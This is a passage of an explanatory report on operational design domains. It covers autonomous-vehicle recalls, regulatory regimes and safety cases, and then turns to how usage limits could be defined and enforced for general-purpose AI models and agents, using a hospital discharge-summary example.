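Waymo said that no collisions or injuries were reported from the closed-lane events, but eleven entries in the autumn are too few to establish that such entries are safe. If each carried a 20% chance of a collision, there would still be about a one-in-twelve chance of getting through all eleven without one. The people most at risk are road workers on foot, who rely on the closure to keep traffic away. On that evidence, the department's decision was reasonable.

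### Floodwater, hand signals and school buses

Detection alone is not enough. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

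Waymo responded the same day by narrowing its "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This resembles the restricted domain of Colwell and colleagues, except that Waymo's staff made the change for the whole fleet, whereas in the 2018 proposal each vehicle restricts its own domain. Like the freeway ban, Waymo's change also excludes many dry roads. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

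The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car apparently treated losing sight of the signal as the end of the signal. Two thresholds prevent a similar mistake with rain by keeping a brief dry reading from restarting the feature. A car that stops for an officer likewise needs positive evidence that it may go. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

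Some failures occur in conditions that a domain monitor should not flag. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after numerous incidents of vehicles passing stopped school buses. Most of these happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. School buses and children are a normal part of city traffic, so a monitor would have been correct to classify these conditions as inside the domain.

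### The overall safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on ordinary streets. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

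The figures come from the company, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash, so they can differ without either being wrong.

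Neither result contradicts California's ban, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still be unfit for a freeway with roadworks. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since its cars have not yet driven far enough on freeways for a reliable comparison. It also ends in June, before the autumn's closed-lane events.

The comparison does include some of the harm from unexpected stops, since Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars stopped in the road. Rear-end crashes fell by less than most other kinds. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. The published totals do not separate rear-end crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle in front from those in which another driver hit the Waymo. They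 also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist. The human figures likewise leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

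## How regulators check that a boundary holds

A car can leave its domain many times without hitting anything, as Waymo's cars did in closed freeway lanes, so a low crash rate does not show that a car stays within its domain. To check the boundary, an outside assessor needs the written domain, evidence from tests inside it, results of attempts to switch the system on outside it, tests of how the car responds when conditions change, and records from cars in everyday use.

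### What an assessor needs

For the motorway feature in the earlier example, the assessor uses the written domain to determine what counts as a failure. Tests inside the domain show whether the car drives safely where it is supposed to work. The maker usually runs most of these tests, and the assessor examines the results and repeats a sample.

Attempts to start the feature outside the domain are easier to test. The assessor drives onto a rural road and presses the button, and the feature should stay off. If it stays off 300 times in a row, the assessor can be 95% confident that it would wrongly start less than 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. However, if drivers make 10,000 such attempts a day, a rate just under 1% still means almost 100 wrong starts a day. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what drivers will do, so 300 attempts on one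 rural road provide little more evidence than one attempt.

To test a domain exit, the assessor starts the feature in permitted conditions and then changes one of them, for example by putting out cones or driving past the end of the motorway. The assessor notes when the car detects the change, whom it warns and where it stops. Records from everyday use then cover situations the testers did not anticipate.

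The assessor has to look at the vehicle as well as the paperwork. The company that ran a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas told NHTSA that trained attendants would be on board, placed where they could take control. The shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, and NTSB (2021) reports that the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller.

### H-17-38 and "no current plans"

US regulators require almost none of this evidence for Level 2 systems. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal performance standard covers Level 2 systems. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA in recommendation H-17-38 to develop a way to verify that carmakers limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for.

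NHTSA (2018) answered that it had "no current plans" to develop such a method. It said it would rely on its power to act against defects if it found a dangerous trend, and it asked the NTSB to close the recommendation.

NHTSA (2020) saw no practical way to cover every system and every condition with one method, and called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". It reasoned that a domain has many dimensions, systems differ widely between makers, and software updates can change a system after the car is on the road. Federal standards must also, by law, be objective and practicable. NHTSA added that a geofence would interfere with testing. A system that works only on mapped highways won't switch on at a test track, so testers cannot safely try out its other limits there.

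The geofence problem looks solvable. A system that does not turn on at a test track outside its geofence has passed the test of that limit. To test the other limits, the maker can supply software that treats the track as an approved road. Ford did something similar for the NTSB's phone test by making the driver monitor in a parked car run as if BlueCruise were on. Updates are harder to handle, but a regulator could require the maker to repeat the relevant tests whenever an update affects the limits.

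NHTSA's point about the number of conditions is stronger, since it would be hard to write an objective test for whether a car's automated system stays off on a slippery road. But a method could begin with road type and speed, which cars already measure. The maker would list the permitted types of road, so NHTSA would not have to decide which are suitable, and the assessor would check that the system does not start on any other type.

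Such a limit would probably make driving less convenient but not less safe. Cicchino (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied cars from two makers and found that those with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking.

The NTSB called NHTSA's reliance on its defect powers "misguided" because it means waiting for problems to occur. Later events support this criticism. The Delray Beach crash came 13 months after NHTSA's first refusal. The Tesla recall came almost five years after the crash and still didn't limit which roads the system could be used on.

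### H-20-2 and the Autopilot investigation

The NTSB made a narrower request in March 2020, after investigating a crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crash barrier. In Recommendation H-20-2, it asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, the foreseeability of misuse, and drivers' ability to use the system outside its domain posed "an unreasonable risk to safety". It also asked NHTSA to make Tesla correct any defect the evaluation found.

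That June, NHTSA replied that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted, and it asked the NTSB to close this recommendation too. Fourteen months later, NHTSA opened the investigation that led to the recall.

Neither recommendation appears to have been closed. NTSB (2023) still rated the response to H-17-38 "unacceptable", while the NTSB rated the response to H-20-2 "acceptable" in its 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes. NHTSA lists both as open, although its list also includes some recommendations that the NTSB closed in March 2026. The different ratings make sense because NHTSA eventually investigated Autopilot but had declined to develop a general method.

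Two private organisations have partly filled the gap by rating Level 2 systems, Consumer Reports since 2023 and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 2024. According to the NTSB, their ratings differ for some vehicles. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, so a good rating did not rule out the weaknesses the NTSB found.

### Why refused activations matter

In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to record "engagement and activation denial", along with driver alerts, system faults and whether the system was available. An activation denial occurs when the driver tries to switch the system on and the car prevents it.

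These records show how well an enforced boundary works. Suppose two carmakers each find 20 cases in which their system ran outside its domain. Their records would look the same if they left out refusals. But if the first maker's cars refused 980 other attempts and the second maker's refused 20, the system ran in 2% of out-of-domain attempts for the first maker and half for the second.

Refusals can also help explain an individual crash. A driver who presses the button and misses the message that the system has refused to turn on may let go of the wheel when nothing is steering. An investigator needs to distinguish such a crash from one in which the system was on and failed, because the remedy is a clearer message rather than better driving software.

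A car can log a refusal only if it detects that it is outside its domain. If it mistakes a rural road for a motorway, it will start the feature and record an ordinary activation. The assessor therefore also has to compare activations with independent information, such as a road map or weather records.

Investigators depend heavily on what each maker chooses to record. US rules for event data recorders, which store data from just before a crash, do not cover Level 2 systems. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add data about automation. It planned to consider adding such data, then dropped the plan in 2025.

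Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in either the San Antonio or the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, the car's BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and the data the car was sending to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module stored only the last two seconds before impact.

The European Union requires event data recorders in passenger cars to store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before an event. This has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. The NTSB expects the requirement to cover Level 2 use in effect, although the rule does not mention Level 2.

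The new recommendation, H-26-3, would amend the rule on event data recorders, so the recorders would probably capture refusals shortly before a crash but miss those on ordinary trips. A regulator needs totals from the whole fleet to calculate the share of attempts that get through. A car could keep a running count of refusals and record the reason for each, which would take very little storage.

NTSB (2026) sent recommendation H-26-3 to NHTSA on 14 April and asked for a reply within 90 days. The NTSB had already rated the recommendation "Open—Unacceptable Response" when issuing it, because H-26-3 replaced 2017 recommendations that NHTSA and its parent department had not acted on.

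### Making the domain part of approval

Other regulators check the domain before a vehicle goes into use. In the United States, the states do this, mainly for driverless cars. Their approaches vary, and NHTSA gives them limited guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

California's rules are among the more demanding. Under regulations dating from 2018, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars must describe the cars' domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles. It must also certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain and explain what they do if they leave it. The department reviews the company's test evidence. The company needs approval before it extends the domain, for example to a new type of road.

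The department can suspend or restrict a permit. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In November 2026, it banned Waymo's cars from freeways but let the rest of the service continue. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes despite the certificate. A company can honestly certify that its cars stay within a limit but be wrong about whether the cars can detect that limit.

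UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including European Union members. The maker documents the system's boundaries and how the system detects them. A national approval authority, or a testing body it appoints, examines the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. If vehicles stop meeting the requirements, the authority can withdraw the approval.

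Regulation 171 is good, though not conclusive, evidence against NHTSA's view that checking Level 2 limits is impractical. It is not conclusive because the assessor judges each system on its own documents instead of applying one method to all of them. Such case-by-case review is easier where an authority approves cars before sale than where manufacturers certify their own.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and other outlets reported. The first, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The second, the global technical regulation mentioned earlier, can also be used by countries with self-certification, such as the United States, but has no direct force until a country writes it into its own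 law.

Under the draft global regulation, the manufacturer describes the domain, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences once the vehicles are in use and report them to the authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer has to combine testing in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

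Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a larger part in setting the boundary. A company applies for authorisation, which specifies the places and circumstances in which the car may drive itself. The government must be satisfied that the car can do so safely and legally there. It can fine a company that breaks the conditions, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025 the government said it expected the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027.

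| Regime | Who writes the domain | Who tests | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules, Level 2 | The maker, if anyone | The maker; no approval before sale | Defect investigation and recall |
| California, driverless cars | The company | The company; the state reviews the evidence | Restriction, suspension or loss of the permit |
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 | The maker | The maker, then an approval authority or its testing body | Loss of approval |
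| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | The maker | The maker, with assessment by an approval authority | Loss of approval |
| Britain, automated driving | The company proposes; the government specifies | The company, with assessment by the government | Fines, suspension or loss of authorisation |

In all five regimes, the maker or operator produces most of the evidence, which is hard to avoid because only the maker can run millions of simulated trips or read every log. An assessor can still choose some tests without telling the maker in advance. Attempts to activate the system outside its domain work well as unannounced tests because they need little equipment.

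### Safety cases and UL 4600

The new UN rules rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover for autonomous products. Philip Koopman, whose list of forgotten attributes appeared earlier, led its development.

UL 4600 requires the developer to define the domain and argue that the definition is complete enough for safety. The argument must also cover how the vehicle detects that it has left the domain, including when the world has changed since the developer wrote the definition, and what the vehicle does next. The standard lists many hazards, which the developer has to address or explain why they don't apply. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. An independent assessor checks whether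 the argument is coherent and supported by the evidence.

To claim that the domain excludes work zones, the maker of the motorway feature would have to show how the car recognises one, how often it fails to, and what happens if the map is out of date. The maker would also have to record unexpected conditions on the road, such as the foam that no taxonomy listed, and revise the argument when one contradicts it.

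### Whether fixed rules date too quickly

Carmakers object that detailed rules go out of date while regulators are still writing them. A limit based on today's cameras may be needlessly strict in three years or miss a fault in a new kind of sensor. US experience partly supports this objection. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2015 to test collision-avoidance systems at high speeds, and the federal braking standard that covers such speeds will not apply until 2029.

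Regulators can set the maker's duty and leave the numbers to the maker. A rule that the system must not start outside its declared domain does not go out of date when cameras improve, because the maker can declare a wider domain and show that the system works there. The UN rules largely take this approach. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. OICA, the international association of carmakers, welcomed the rules. The FIA, the federation of motoring organisations, describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework and wants close monitoring of the vehicles on the road.

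This flexibility makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. Without a pass mark, a skilled assessor may reject an argument that an inexperienced one accepts. Countries that apply UN Regulations generally recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved after a weak assessment in one country can end up on the roads of many others.

Voluntary schemes also let a maker with a weak case stay out. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary federal review of automated driving systems. The Transportation Trades Department, a group of American transport unions, supported the proposal's limits on operational design domains but argued for mandatory standards, saying that a voluntary programme essentially asks makers to regulate themselves. NHTSA's earlier experience with voluntary safety self-assessments supports the unions. NHTSA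 invited developers to submit them but did not evaluate them, and the NTSB found that many contained no meaningful safety or technical information.

Regulators can use different methods for different requirements. A fixed test suits a yes-or-no requirement, such as that a car will not start on a road outside its declared domain, and the test will still make sense after the software changes. A safety case with regular reports from the road is better for assessing whether a car recognises every kind of work zone, because that question has no yes-or-no answer.

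## Defining an operating domain for general-purpose AI

A regulator needs a written domain to check whether an automated vehicle stays within its limits. Makers of general-purpose AI models rarely write anything as specific, because people use the same model to debug code, summarise contracts and ask about a rash. Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending operational design domains to such models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper published by the security company Trail of Bits.

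### Why assess one use at a time

According to Khlaaf, most audits of algorithms measure general properties of a system without considering where people will use it. An assessor who audits a general-purpose model this way has to consider every possible use and all its risks, which makes the task "intractable". The assessor also can't say how serious an error is without knowing the use, since a wrong number does little harm in a pub quiz but could kill someone in a drug dose.

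Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She argues that insisting on first evaluating a model for all conceivable tasks would be just as unproductive, and that assessors should instead assess the risks of each intended use separately.

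The comparison suits a finished product better than the model inside it. The same model may run in a hospital, a bank and a court, much as one type of engine may power several types of aircraft. Aviation regulators certify engines separately, with operating limits that the aircraft maker must follow. A model developer could likewise publish limits for the model, and each company that builds a product on it could assess that product.

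Assessing products separately can miss risks they share. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to look for correlated failures across high-stakes uses. If a hospital, a bank and a court rely on models with the same flaw, all three could fail at the same time, even though each assessor had judged the risk tolerable.

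### The five categories

Khlaaf borrowed the layout of her taxonomy from the 2018 US framework for driving, but replaced its categories with five of her own.

| Category | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | The people involved in building, using or overseeing the system, and those it affects | End users, data owners, data labellers |
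| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Sensors, training data, input data, source code |
| Protected characteristics | Traits of people whom the system may treat worse | Race, age, disability |
| Assets | Things of value to the organisation | Data, money, computing power |

The second category lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", such as taking responsibility for a decision or slowing it down. Khlaaf wants assessors to name the role because companies often say that a person oversees the system without saying what that person is supposed to do.

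Inputs, which are central to a car's operating domain, are only one item in the "vector" category. The categories cover the whole life of a system, including its training and maintenance.

### From categories to hazard entries

An assessor first chooses an application and a level of detail, such as the system's design or its source code. The assessor then works through the categories, considers what could go wrong when they interact, and records each hazard as a row in a table.

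Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer classifier whose training data does not properly represent some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the potential effect is that it misses a cancer or labels it benign. Khlaaf lists the application as human health, the user as the end user, the vector as training data, the protected characteristic as race and the asset as data.

Each entry's score combines severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In her appendix, Khlaaf gives the classifier a 2B, meaning "critical" and "probable". The severity rating looks too mild, since a missed skin cancer can be fatal and her definition of "catastrophic" includes death.

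The assessor then adds mitigations, such as collecting more images of darker skin, and scores the hazard again. These mitigations become safety requirements for the system. The process repeats until no undesirable risk remains.

For a single application, the main items on Khlaaf's lists include 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 6,384 combinations. An assessor can't write an entry for each one. The categories work better as prompts that help a team notice hazards it would otherwise overlook, though they don't show that the team has found every hazard.

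### Does this define a domain?

A car's domain consists of operating conditions, but two of Khlaaf's five categories mostly describe who or what could be harmed. Besides the classifier, her examples include a calculation error that makes an autonomous vehicle accelerate out of control and a worker distressed by labelling hateful text. Only the classifier's trigger is a condition of use. The worker is harmed during training, so limiting where the finished model operates would not help.

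Khlaaf has grounds for including protected characteristics, since a risk assessment has to consider who may be hurt, and a protected characteristic can also be an operating condition if the system works worse for some people. "Lighter skin only" might accurately describe what the classifier can handle. But a clinic that enforced this limit would turn patients away because of their skin colour, so better training data is usually the right remedy. Two separate lists would be clearer, one of conditions of use and one of the people and things at risk.

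Khlaaf's proposal also contains no mechanism for keeping a system inside its domain. Without one, users may ignore the limit, as drivers could with Tesla's written limit for Autosteer. J3016 doesn't supply a mechanism either, and a boundary has to be written down before anyone can enforce it. The mitigations in a hazard entry can include enforcement, such as a login that admits only doctors, but the proposal leaves the hardest part, enforcing the domain, to others.

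The third gap is probability. Khlaaf says that estimating it is beyond the scope of her paper, but explains why it is difficult. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part wears out, but software fails because of its design. With machine learning, the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. The probability letter in a score such as 2B is therefore largely a judgement.

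The bands can also be wide. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" ranges from one in 1,000 to one in 10. If a hospital writes 40 discharge summaries a day, an "occasional" error could occur once every 25 days or four times a day.

A defined domain makes probabilities easier to estimate, because the assessor knows which cases to sample. If reviewers check 500 typical summaries and find a certain error in 10, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.6%. The estimate holds only if the sample has the same mix of cases as everyday use, as Wiesbrock showed with cats and dogs.

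Sampling works less well for rare errors. If the reviewers find no fatal errors in 500 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At 40 summaries a day, that rate would mean about one fatal error every four days.

### What later proposals would limit

More recent proposals for language models and AI agents (models that act through software tools) use terms such as "operational envelope" and "scope", but they limit quite different things.

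| Proposal | What it would define or limit |
|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues (2025) | Intended purposes, types of user and deployment settings, which the developer documents |
| *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) | An agent's tasks and tools |
| Tuan and Sanyal (2026) | An agent's actions, subjects and autonomy |
| Hollek and colleagues (2026) | Users and uses, and which responses are acceptable |
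| Xu and colleagues (2026) | The information a model receives |

Limits on tools are the easiest to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools they need. An agent with no payment tool and no way to get one can't make a payment, regardless of the instructions in a user's request or a document.

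*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) adds several other limits in a five-part "Agent Operational Envelope", which covers permitted actions, permitted subjects, rules that must always hold, applicable regulations and a level of autonomy. The levels of autonomy range from a person approving every action to the agent working alone and reporting afterwards.

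One example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial company. It may flag suspicious transactions, file reports with the authorities and refer cases to a person, but it may not approve loans or trade. It must never tell customers that it has reported them. The agent stays within its operating domain only if every step satisfies all of these limits. Software can check exactly whether an action is on the permitted list, but checking that no message to a customer hints at a report requires interpreting language.

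Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from structured descriptions of each industry's rules. These scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imaginary users. However, their advantage over scenarios a model wrote when simply prompted to was not statistically reliable. Tuan and Sanyal had listed the requirements in advance, but their scenarios still missed more than half of them.

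They also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The envelope would not have excluded these names, since the agent was doing a permitted task on a permitted subject and Vietnamese names are routine inputs at a Vietnamese bank.

An ordinary input can produce many different answers, which is one reason to limit outputs as well as inputs. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Hungarian sentence that refers to a doctor with a genderless pronoun. A rule-based translator writes "he/she", while a neural one may write only "he". A limit on inputs could prevent this only by excluding a normal sentence.

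Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, describe a system's "operating environment" and its "operational envelope". The environment covers who uses the system, how they use it and what is out of scope. The envelope defines which responses are acceptable. In their example, a public chatbot for a measles outbreak must not increase the risk of transmission. Because this requirement is too vague to test, they break it down into criteria that an assessor can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". One criterion is that the chatbot must ask whether the person has been vaccinated if they haven't said.

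Another criterion is that the chatbot must decline questions about other diseases. This is difficult because a parent whose child has a fever and a rash may not know whether it is measles. To apply the limit strictly, the chatbot would need a diagnosis before deciding whether to answer.

Hollek and colleagues weight each criterion by how much harm a failure could cause, then measure what share of the total weight the tests cover. If there are two criteria, asking about vaccination (weight 9) and asking the patient's name (weight 1), testing only the first gives 90% coverage. This sensibly puts the dangerous failures first, but a criterion that nobody wrote down has no weight, so a score of 100% could still leave out something important.

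In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the proposal closest to an input limit. They design the "context" that a system gives a model, such as retrieved documents and past messages, to satisfy the rules of a particular field. They distinguish hard rules from soft guidance, and explicit rules from those that exist only in professionals' habits and judgement, which someone has to put into words before software can apply them.

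### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The legal counterpart to the declared boundary in the European Union's AI Act is a system's "intended purpose", defined as the use that its provider (usually the developer) intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in its advertising and sales material as well as in its instructions. A company therefore can't rely on a narrow limit in the manual while advertising a much broader use.

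The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition in J3016 has no equivalent. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse.

These concepts are difficult to apply to a model with no single purpose, so the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The model's developer must document the tasks the model is intended for and the kinds of system it can be built into. A company that builds a product on the model then specifies that product's intended purpose.

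An organisation that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). This fits Khlaaf's argument, because the organisation that chooses the use is best placed to assess it.

Defining an operating domain works less well when nobody has formally chosen a use. Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. The hospital may not know, and the chatbot's terms may forbid medical use. But the developer can foresee that doctors will do this anyway, so a prohibition in the terms, like a warning in a car manual, does little to prevent it.

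The duties that depend most on intended purpose are not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices take effect in 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

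### A domain for hospital discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant on a general-purpose model to draft discharge summaries. A patient's family doctor reads these to learn what happened in hospital, which medicines have changed and what follow-up the patient needs. The hospital defines an operating domain for the assistant with eight conditions.

| Condition | Can software check it? | What the check could miss |
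|---|---|---|
| A doctor on the patient's ward makes the request | Yes, from the login | Someone else using a computer that the doctor left unlocked |
| The patient is an adult | Yes, from the date of birth | A date that someone entered wrongly |
| The notes are typed, with no scanned pages | Yes, from the file format | Few cases, if the software also looks for images inside documents |
| The notes all concern this patient | Partly, by matching patient numbers | A note filed under the wrong patient |
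| All test results are back | Partly, by looking for orders without results | Tests at another hospital |
| The medicines list is up to date | Partly, by comparing it with the prescribing system | A change that nobody entered there |
| The notes are accurate | No | |
| The doctor reads the draft before signing it | No, although software can record how long the draft was open | |

Software can easily check the first three conditions, which concern the user, the patient's age and the file format. It can't check the last two, which may matter most to the patient. The last condition raises a problem similar to Ford's with driver attention. The hospital could require the draft to stay open for a minute, but the doctor might be on the phone instead of reading it.

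The hospital can limit the task itself without judging any requests. If the screen has a "Draft summary" button and no text box, a doctor can't ask the assistant to recommend a dose. This could also matter legally, since a tool that recommends doses is more likely to count as a medical device than one that only drafts letters. However, the notes the assistant reads are still free text and can contain almost anything.

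The distinctions from Xu and colleagues can help the hospital decide which requirements belong in the software. "Patient numbers must match" is an explicit, hard rule, so a program can block a draft that breaks it. "Mention whatever the family doctor needs to know" depends on professional judgement. The hospital could ask family doctors what they look for and turn some of their answers into rules, but it would still need a doctor to notice what those rules leave out.

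The hospital could record one of the main hazards in Khlaaf's format like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft tells the patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the hospital's doctors have stopped |
| Trigger | The doctors recorded their decision only in a free-text note |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | Hospital doctor, family doctor and patient |
| Vector | Input data |
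| Protected characteristic | Age, since older patients tend to take more medicines |
| Asset | The patient's record |
| Potential effect | The patient has a serious bleed |
| Score | 1C (catastrophic, occasional) |
| Mitigation | Block any draft whose medicines differ from those in the prescribing system |

The mitigation fails for this trigger. If the doctors recorded their decision only in a note, the prescribing system still lists the drug, so the draft matches the system and the error passes the check. The hospital would do better to have the doctor confirm each medicine separately, although a busy doctor might click through the list without reading it.

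Writing the entry was still useful because it exposed the flaw before anyone used the assistant. Writing only "the draft may contain errors" would not have exposed it.

### Whether human categories match where models fail

The hospital chose its conditions using human categories, such as adult patients and typed notes. It might also want to exclude "complex" cases, but this would help only if the model tends to fail on cases that people consider complex.

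In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, but it answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in only 92.4% of families.

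People and models did poorly on different kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. A doctor's sense of which cases are simple may therefore be a poor guide to which ones the assistant will get right.

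How the researchers chose questions may have exaggerated this reversal. They kept a question only if at least one model in an initial panel got it wrong. In areas where models are strong, such as logic, this may have required trickier questions, which people would also find harder. The models and the people also answered somewhat different sets of questions, so Kelly and colleagues compare only the order of the categories.

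The hospital's exclusion of scanned pages does fit the results, since about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Software can also enforce this limit easily. Some failures would remain, because the nine best models met the stricter standard only 83% to 97% of the time on families of text-only questions.

Narrower categories are much less useful. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the top 12 models failed, depending on the model, it failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A tester who tried one variant from such a family would have a three-in-four chance of missing the faulty one.

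Different models often fail on the same variant, so these failures are not random. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in a combined 11 of 324. Something about that variant makes models fail, but a limit on "spatial reasoning" would also exclude the three easy ones.

The percentages don't show how often the assistant would make mistakes in a hospital, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused failures and tested single questions without tools. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made this question different. That pattern could still plausibly matter in a hospital.

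Most patients go home on aspirin after a heart attack. If doctors withheld it from one patient because of a bleeding ulcer, a model that had learned the usual pattern might still list it among the patient's medications. The hospital would struggle to exclude such patients from the model's inputs in advance, because their notes may differ from those of other heart patients by only a sentence.

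## Enforcing limits on what a language model is asked and reads

The hospital in the previous example could replace its assistant's text box with a single button. Most products built on language models keep the text box, so people can ask for anything. A company that wants to limit requests can forbid some in its terms of use, instruct or train the model to decline them, or screen them with a separate program. It can also restrict what users can enter or which tools the model can use.

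### Terms of use and age limits

Terms of use give a company grounds to close an account, but they don't stop a request from reaching the model.

Age limits show how little effect such terms can have. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that the most popular AI chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. But Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that studies how children use media, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or an AI companion (a chatbot that plays the part of a friend).

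Use rises steadily with age, from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds, or nine to ten percentage points a year. If the limit made many children wait, use would jump at 13. With about 135 children at each age, each figure could be off by roughly eight points, so the survey might miss a small effect of the limit but probably not a large one.

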